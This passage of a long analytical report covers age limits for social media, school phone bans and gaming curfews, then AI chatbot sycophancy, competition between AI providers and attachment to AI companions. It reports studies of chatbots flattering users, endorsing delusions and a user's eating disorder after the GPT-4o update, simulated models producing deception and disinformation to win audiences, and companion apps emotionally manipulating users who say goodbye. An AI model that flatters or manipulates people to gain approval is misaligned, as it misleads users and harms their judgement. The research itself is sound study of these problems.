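| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Thought children without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

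A fall of ten percentage points is about 200,000 children nationwide. Most of the 4.7 million accounts must therefore have been dormant or duplicates, or have belonged to children who kept or opened another. Of the 13 per cent of children who went from having an account to having none, most still used the platforms without one. Guest use may be less absorbing, since one child complained that it was "limited", but the survey found no drop in how often children used social media.

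Most children who kept their accounts did not need to evade the age checks. Half of those who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said the check had got their age wrong. Only 7 per cent had used a VPN, which hides a user's location. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a separate study of 408 adolescents that found more evasion. Between 15 and 19 per cent used fake accounts, and up to 29 per cent used someone else's account.

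That study also included older teenagers, who provide a rough comparison group. Daily use rose among those over 16, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and stayed level among the youngest. The law may therefore have reduced daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds a little more than their before-and-after drop suggests.

The eSafety survey found no change in sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing. Most children were still using social media, so the survey provides almost no evidence about what a well-enforced age limit would do. Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 provides better evidence, because the site reached whole campuses at different times. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is somewhat more than people gained by leaving Facebook individually in 2020,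 though early Facebook was very different from TikTok and the students were adults.

The increases in messaging and gaming suggest that some activity moved. Use of Pinterest also rose, from 17 to 22 per cent of children, as did use of Reddit, one of the restricted platforms, from 6 to 9 per cent. The first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second during term, so the seasons could explain some of these changes. Messaging a friend may also be a better use of time than watching strangers' videos, in which case a move from one to the other would be a success.

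The most encouraging result is that social pressure eased. Fewer children thought that those without social media were missing out, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 per cent. These changes could weaken a product market trap, though eSafety warns that they may reflect publicity about the law more than children losing their accounts. Weak enforcement can also make the trap worse for children who obey, such as one teenager who felt left out because friends still had Instagram.

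A platform that checks ages strictly loses young users to rivals that don't, so each platform has a reason to move slowly unless the penalty is large. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, or about US$76 million (InternetUA, *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube*, 2026), which Meta earns in under four hours. The government was by then preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). Opponents had challenged the law itself, with hearings due in November (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026).

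### Phones in schools

Schools have an easier task because staff can see whether a pupil is holding a phone. When a rule covers the whole class, pupils also don't miss a group chat that everyone else is reading.

Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools, some that restricted phones and some that allowed them. Pupils at the restrictive schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, including about 30 minutes less on social media. But total daily use and mental wellbeing were similar at both kinds of school. The simplest explanation is that pupils caught up after school. However, schools choose their own policies, and those with the worst phone problems may be the most likely to restrict phones, which would hide a benefit.

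A study from Norway is more favourable to bans. Sara Abrahamsson (2024) compared middle schools that banned phones at different times and found that girls' visits to specialists for psychological problems fell by almost 60 per cent after a ban. Such a large effect from restricting phones for part of the day is hard to believe without confirmation elsewhere, especially given the English result.

The evidence on learning is better. Alp Sungu, Pradeep Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at ten Indian colleges. Requiring students to hand in their phones before class raised their grades by 0.086 standard deviations, with the largest gains among weaker students, but did not change their overall wellbeing. In Florida, David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that a school phone ban led to more suspensions in its first year and slightly higher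 test scores in its second.

The Indian students who had given up their phones in class became more supportive of rules requiring this than students who had kept theirs. They may have learnt that class was better without phones, or the rule may have changed their tastes, as a product can. Either way, a survey taken before a restriction starts may underestimate how many students will accept it afterwards.

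### Gaming curfews in South Korea and China

Gaming curfews are the oldest of these access rules. From November 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Companies enforced the curfew through the national identity numbers that players used to register, so a child could get around it by using a parent's number. Mobile games, which became far more popular over the following decade, were exempt. Jiyun Choi and colleagues (2018) found that the curfew had practically no effect on how much time adolescents spent online. South Korea abolished the curfew at the start of 2022.

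China set stricter limits in November 2019, when it restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined about 7 billion hours of play in China before and after the rule and found no evidence that heavy gaming had declined. Their data did not separate children from adults, so a fall among children could have been too small to show in the total. The data also covered only games built with one company's software.

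From September 2021 China allowed minors to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of time spent on its Chinese games that month, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier. This figure measures compliance, since it counts only time on accounts registered to minors and misses children playing on an adult's account. A Chinese games industry association claimed in 2022 that more than three-quarters of minors now played for less than three hours a week. The association had an interest in reporting success, but a rule this strict probably reduced play among children who couldn't borrow an adult's account.

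To catch children using accounts registered to adults, Tencent began using facial recognition on people who played on those accounts late at night. Anyone who refused or failed the check lost access until the next day, so enforcing the children's limit meant checking adults too.

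## Chatbots that flatter: what users reward and what it does to them

People ask chatbots whether they were right in a quarrel, whether a business idea is any good and whether to leave a partner. The answer can change how the user sees the quarrel, and therefore how good the answer seems. A chatbot's advice can change a judgement in minutes, while a video feed probably takes months to change its users' standards, if it changes them at all.

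Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant. Companies use customers' approval both to train chatbots and to decide which version to release, so flattery can get into the product without anyone planning it.

### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, and its developer then trains it on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct. Another might come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each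 reply.

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for expected approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total score and accuracy for the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for two-fifths, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A modest change in the weights can therefore change how the model responds to all users.

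People's preference for agreement is weaker than this example assumes, at least on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. The rest were ties. In the collection with the weakest preference, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. Much of the preference was also for agreement in cases where the user was right.

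The exceptions matter for personal advice. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. But annotators from five countries, working on a project about diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. So training a chatbot on people's approval can teach it to flatter, but how much depends on whose approval the developer collects and on what subjects.

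Developers also use AI models to judge answers, and this can introduce flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness, and some of the schemes rewarded answers that agreed with the user's views. They trained a small model on 20 schemes of this kind, and it agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent after training on schemes that stressed the opposite values. Because they had picked values likely to have this effect, the result shows that the effect is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

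### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

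OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

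Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement and got it. Several journalists who wanted to write about the problem had already contacted the software developer Simon Willison (Willison, 2025).

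By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Free users got it back before paying ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially attributed the behaviour to relying too much on short-term feedback.

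The episode shows that users can notice flattery quickly, but this case was unusually easy to notice. The change was large and sudden, so regular users could compare the new replies with those of the week before. Someone who first opened ChatGPT that Friday had no earlier replies for comparison, and a slower drift over a year might have drawn few complaints.

It also shows why OpenAI's test missed the problem. Praise for one's own business plan is pleasant and may be deserved, and someone rating a single reply can't see that everyone else is getting similar praise. OpenAI cited early usage data and user feedback as reasons for acting, but not customers leaving for a rival. Complaints seem to have prompted the kind of correction that competition normally brings about through lost sales.

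Users have worked out ways to detect milder flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit between July and December 2025. Some users submitted plans they knew were bad, others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, and one pretended to be somebody else.

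These people had already become suspicious, so the study can't show how many users never do. Their memories aren't always reliable either. One recalled ChatGPT's April version as objective and those after May as flattering, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. Researchers have done little to find out how many users notice flattery. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the measurement studies it reviewed had asked people whether they perceived it.

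### Quarrels and apologies

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people's view of their own conduct. They first measured how common flattery was in 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge disputes, all written by people the forum had found to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

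They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved.

Approval made people surer that they were right. They rated themselves 43 to 62 per cent higher on being right in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent higher in the real ones. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 21 to 28 per cent lower in the imagined disputes and 10 per cent lower in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

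Yet people preferred the approving chatbot. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher, trusted it more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

Labeling replies as AI-written would probably not protect users. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A cooler, more machine-like tone did not change the effect either.

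The main weakness of these experiments is that they lacked a neutral comparison. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. After the live chats, participants who had received disapproval rated how right they were at about 4.2 out of 7, and those who had received approval at about 5.2. The difference could be due entirely to the criticism, if participants would have rated themselves 5.2 without any chat, or entirely to the flattery, if they would have rated themselves 4.2. Nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts either, so some of them may have been right to stand firm.

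### Judging an adviser by its own advice

A chatbot's advice is harder to judge than a café's coffee, which a customer can taste. The user has to decide whether the advice was right, but the advice has just influenced that judgement, which the user will also rely on when deciding whether to use the chatbot again.

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot about a quarrel they had, and 50 of them were in the wrong. A candid chatbot gives everyone the correct verdict. The 50 who were right agree with it, but only 25 of the other 50 accept that they were wrong. A flattering chatbot tells all 100 that they were right, and only five of those who were wrong doubt it.

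| Chatbot | Correct verdicts | Users who think the verdict was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 100 | 75 |
| Flattering | 50 | 95 |

A company that compared thumbs-up ratings would release the flattering version. These numbers are invented, but the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also favored flattery.

Advice about quarrels is a credence good, like the supposedly safer light cigarette, because users may never find out whether it was right. If the friendship ends, they can blame the friend. Feedback is clearer on other subjects, since code that a chatbot praised either runs or fails, and a bad business plan eventually loses money. The recognition condition is therefore most likely to fail in personal matters. Some of the harm there also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who didn't choose the chatbot.

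### Advice that drew opposed people together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) obtained a much more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to divide money between a savings account and a fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chat, after talking for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

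The ordinary chatbot did flatter people. It supported the participant's leaning in 62 per cent of the considerations it raised, compared with 77 per cent for the more flattering version.

Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more flattering version narrowed it by only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. Extra flattery therefore removed most of the narrowing but did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

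Few researchers had expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249, and 82 per cent predicted that the chatbot would make choices diverge, though the survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy.

One explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, so only unexpected flattery misleads them. Suppose they know that a chatbot adds 2 points to an honest mark out of 10. If it gives a plan 7, they read that as 5, the honest mark. If a new version adds 3 and gives the same plan 8, they read that as 6, which is one point too high. Consistent with this explanation, the chatbot made choices converge more among people who used AI at least weekly, although frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

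On questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors, so the advice helped. But there is no correct amount to give a stranger, so convergence on that question isn't necessarily an improvement. The chatbot may simply have pulled everyone towards the same view. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but either good advice or flattery could have caused that.

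After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and one of these choices took effect for a random 1 per cent of participants. About 65 per cent wanted the same one again. Making the chatbot more flattering lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points, and people found it slightly less useful and enjoyable. These differences are tiny, so they are better evidence that people don't want extra flattery than that they dislike it. The choice of model had a larger effect, as people were over 5 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

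Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages for the same decisions to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones from September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. But the average imbalance has not risen since 2024, and about three-quarters of the models flattered less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

### How both results can hold

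| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the advice | Quarrels, imagined or real | 30 economic and social decisions |
| Comparison | Approving chatbot with disapproving one | Ordinary chatbot with no chat, and with a more flattering one |
| Effect on users | Approval made them surer they were right | Ordinary chat drew opposed choices together, extra flattery mostly undid this |
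| Measure of demand | Ratings and stated intention to return | Ratings and a choice that sometimes counted |
| Which version users preferred | The approving one | The less flattering one, very slightly |

In both studies, a more flattering chatbot left people closer to their original view than a less flattering one did. Only Conlon and Schwardmann compare outcomes with and without AI advice, and in their 30 decisions people fared quite well with it.

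That answer may not extend to quarrels. A man will more easily give up a leaning about a savings account that he formed a minute ago than the belief that he has been a good husband. Conlon and Schwardmann found at least as much convergence in decisions with a moral side, but these involved small sums and strangers. They accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

The results on demand are also compatible if people like some approval but not too much. Suppose chatbots range from 0, which criticises everything, to 10, which praises everything, and users like 6 best. Cheng and colleagues compared something like a 1 with a 6, Conlon and Schwardmann compared something like a 6 with a 9, and users preferred the 6 both times.

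In that case competition would lead companies to 6 and keep them there, which fits the flat trend across models since 2024. But if a 4 would serve users better, competition gives no company a reason to offer it. Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence should reassure anyone who feared a race towards ever more flattery, but it doesn't show that competition is removing existing flattery.

The trend may also miss flattery that depends on knowing the user. The 102 models received a standard message from a stranger, but many chatbots now remember their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before a question that invited flattery. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by an average of 7 percentage points. If companies compete by offering better memory, flattery could increase even if the underlying models stayed the same.

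### What people approve of in real conversations

Experiments last minutes, and participants know that someone is watching. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement or take over decisions that depended on the user's values. They used AI models to classify the conversations, without seeing users' private messages themselves.

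Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still mean 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

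The chatbot risked distorting users' beliefs mainly through flattery, and much less often by making things up. Typically, users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. In some conversations the chatbot repeatedly agreed that family members or government agencies were persecuting the user.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings like these helped to mislead OpenAI, though people who rate conversations may not be typical users. A model used in Anthropic-style training to predict preferences also sometimes favoured the riskier reply, although it was built to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

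Whether people later recognised the harm depended on its form. Many of those who had sent a partner or relative a message written by the chatbot regretted it at once, often complaining that "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept those beliefs. A partner's bad reaction is hard to miss, but someone who believes in a conspiracy can treat any setback as further proof of it.

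These risks became more common in the conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models may have changed, different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal questions. The rise is therefore compatible with the flat trend that Conlon and Schwardmann found, since they measured only how models answer a fixed set of messages.

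Some people have good reason to seek approval. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation and said it helped them. Someone who has just left a violent partner may need support more than a balanced account of both sides. But the same warm reply can comfort one person and confirm another's delusion, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which happened.

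### Switching between assistants

Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving a social network, because users don't need their friends to move with them. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82 per cent used at least two and 53 per cent at least three. Asked about a 25 per cent price rise, a fifth of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would move to a competitor, and fewer than half said they would keep their plan.

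The respondents came mainly from technology forums, and four in five used AI daily, so they probably switch more than most people do. People who have grown emotionally attached to one model are a separate case. But for ordinary questions, the exit condition seems to hold well.

But few people leave because of flattery. When Awan and colleagues asked about the most frustrating limitation of chatbots, 22 per cent of the 170 answers mentioned invented facts, 15 per cent refusals or censorship, and only 3 per cent (five answers) sycophancy. Companies therefore have much stronger reasons to compete on accuracy and permissiveness than on candour.

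Getting a second opinion from another assistant could help people recognise flattery. It helps less if every assistant leans towards the user, as all 102 did in Conlon and Schwardmann's test, because their agreement may look like independent confirmation. A user could also keep asking different assistants until one agreed.

The first assistant people use may shape how they judge the others. In one survey, ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had used another assistant first rated it 2.82. But people who came to ChatGPT after another assistant may have been harder to please from the start, and the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

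### Theory and simulation of competing providers

Competition might serve users well even if no provider fully shares their goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user who deals with several AI systems, each with somewhat different goals from the user's. It finds that competition between them can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned system would, provided that some weighted average of their goals comes close to the user's.

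Suppose a user cares equally about accuracy and kindness. One provider gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and kindness 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Neither matches the user, but a mixture of three parts of the first to four parts of the second gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the condition holds.

Now suppose both providers also put a weight of 0.3 on keeping the user chatting, which the user doesn't care about. Every mixture of the two then contains that same 0.3 weight, so the condition fails. Adding a dozen more providers wouldn't help if they all earned money in the same way. Variety protects users against errors that differ between companies, but not against a bias they all share.

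The paper's tests support the more hopeful case. Its simulated providers were made by giving a language model reworded versions of the same instructions, for tasks such as recommending films. Some mixture of these providers soon matched the user's goals well, even when no single provider was close. In further simulations, competition reliably improved the user's results when the condition roughly held. But rewording produces differences that have little to do with profit, whereas real companies all want customers to return.

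El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated the opposite case by training language models to win over audiences.

| Simulated contest | Gain for the model | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

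This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so the largest one may reflect a low starting point. The audiences were simulated, and real voters or shoppers might be harder or easier to fool. The models were also writing on behalf of sellers and candidates rather than advising users.

The two studies reach different conclusions largely because they measure success differently. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* measures how well the user's own goals are served, while in El and Zou's contests a model wins if the audience likes its message. For a coding assistant these can be nearly the same, because the user soon sees whether the code works. But someone asking about a quarrel may like advice that doesn't serve their goals. In that case, adding rivals means more companies compete for the same mistaken approval.

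### Making candour easier to compare

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if users in an A/B test liked the model. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help when users come to regret advice, but less when the advice has permanently changed their minds.

Users can ask for criticism themselves. Some users in Noshin and colleagues' study gave ChatGPT a stern persona or told it not to flatter them. Such prompts work as a mild commitment device, but users can delete them as soon as the criticism hurts, and people who don't notice flattery have no reason to write them.

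Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests of sycophancy before release. Such tests could reveal large differences between models. On Bhattacharjee and colleagues' questions, when the models had no user profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent for the best of the 14 models to 47.88 per cent for the worst. So companies can already build chatbots that rarely agree inappropriately, and published scores would give users information they can't get from their own conversations.

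A test that measures only how often a chatbot agrees with users could do harm, because a company can lower that rate by making its chatbot contradict people who are right. The test therefore has to judge whether each user deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough to separate the best models from the worst but not to settle a dispute over a single reply.

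## AI companions and personal agents: attachment as a barrier to leaving

People can take an ordinary question to a different chatbot in a minute. Leaving is harder for someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years, or whose assistant knows their family, diary and shopping habits. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer characters as friends, partners or mentors, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of the 2,028 British adults surveyed had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year.

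### Losing a character and losing a history

A user who changes provider can lose their settings and the information their old assistant had stored about them, as well as the character itself. Replacing the settings and information takes time, but the user could transfer much of this in a file. They may also miss the character as they would miss a friend. This is an emotional barrier to switching, and a file may do little to reduce it. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) could have rebuilt a character on another service, but "it would not feel like the same companion".

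Suppose a rival's product would be worth 4 more over the coming year to each of two users.

| User | Gain from the better rival | Loss of memory | Loss of the character | Net gain from moving | Net gain if memory moves too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to a companion | 4 | 3 | 6 | −5 | −2 |
| Uses an agent for errands | 4 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Portable memory would let the rival win the second user but not the first. The first user's provider could raise its price or worsen its service by almost 5 before that user left.

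Attachment isn't a market failure in itself. People don't drop an old friend when they meet a wittier one, and part of a companion's value may be the shared past. But a company controls the AI companion, and can change its personality or raise the price.

### Replika in 2023

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted with their users now replied with "let's change the subject".

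*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and those mentioning refunds from 3 to 321. People who didn't mind the change had less reason to post, so these figures can't show how many users were distressed. But the share of negative posts had not risen during the same period in 2022.

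In late March Luka gave people who had joined before February the option to restore their old companions. Complaints and refund requests may have won users this option, which no rival could offer because none had those companions. Customers who had bought Replika's yearly subscription for about $70 or its lifetime one for $300 couldn't pressure the company by cancelling next month's payment.

The researchers then asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold towards them. Users rated how much they would mourn the old companion at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 if nothing had changed. The rating fell to 39 if the company offered to restore the old companion.

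Users could experience even a technical improvement as a loss. In another experiment, some users imagined an update that let their companion talk to thousands more people and fall in love with hundreds of them. They agreed that the new version was technically more capable, but rated how much they would mourn at 40, compared with 14 for users whose companion stayed the same. A rival with a better model faces the same difficulty, because attached users don't judge a companion mainly by what it can do.

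### The protests over GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model unusually flattering. On 7 August, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

The switch to GPT-5 helps to separate the two barriers to leaving. Users kept the same provider and app but lost the way one model talked to them, which portable data would not have restored.

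Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Few described moving to another provider. Lai attributes this to users seeing the companion and the model as inseparable. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

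Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the protest up to March 2026 and sorted them with a language model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or the relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. Only 11 per cent mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working together. GPT-4o's character seems to have mattered more to these users than stored information, although most posts about shared history also mentioned the relationship.

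The protesters were a small group. The posts in Wu's dataset came from 6,270 accounts, and OpenAI (2026) said in January that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates GPT-4o's appeal, because free users could no longer choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users set up their own versions through the API, the service that lets outside software use OpenAI's models. On 17 February OpenAI also removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, leaving a version from November 2024. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as warmer replacements, but GPT-5.1 was gone from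 ChatGPT by 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Real value, dependence or both

Users would object to losing either a good product or one they struggle to do without, so their protests don't show which kind they had. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were worse. Many of the posts don't fit that reading. A writer who had spent months learning how to get good drafts from GPT-4o lost something useful, whether or not they were also fond of it.

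Kirk and colleagues offer a way to tell value from dependence by tracking liking and wanting separately. If an experience is valuable, people should keep enjoying it as they keep seeking it. Dependence is more likely if they want it more while enjoying it less.

One study assigned 2,028 participants to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people who had the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

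About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, but 45 per cent came to both like and want it more. Ratings vary from week to week, so some people would fall into the first group by chance. The comparison between versions of the AI is more reliable, and it implies that relationship-seeking behaviour puts about 4 more people in every 100 into the first group, or 9 more if they also talk about emotional subjects. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, and sadness about losing it isn't necessarily a sign of dependence.

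Participants could easily tell whether the model remembered earlier conversations, but memory mostly made no difference to how much they liked it or how attached they became. Four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter.

### Loneliness and wellbeing

The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood just after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes other experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3 per cent credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but even a small real effect would matter a great deal.

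A 21-day trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) assigned 183 people to either chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, so companions are evidently not addictive for everyone who tries one.

Heavy chatbot users seem worse off than light users. In a study by MIT and OpenAI researchers, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Loneliness fell slightly on average, but every participant used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could explain the fall. Participants who chose to use it for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less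 of other people. But the longer use may not have caused this, because people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk to it more.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these studies, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. The associations were very small, and the study measured engagement, time with others and later wellbeing in the same survey, so it also can't establish which came first.

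The results on leaving are more encouraging. About a quarter of the 439 (108) had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to have stayed than others who had used it just as heavily. Attachment therefore makes leaving harder for some people, but most of them can still leave.

The same person can also benefit from a product and depend on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but showed more signs of problematic use. The best test for such people would be to ask them again after several months without the product. If former GPT-4o users still missed it after half a year and had found nothing as good, that would suggest real value, whereas relief among most of them would suggest dependence.

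### What companions do when users say goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a companion app before they leave, which gives the app a chance to keep them that a video feed lacks. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used a language model to play the user and sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. They counted replies that tried to keep the user by emotional means, such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something interesting to come.

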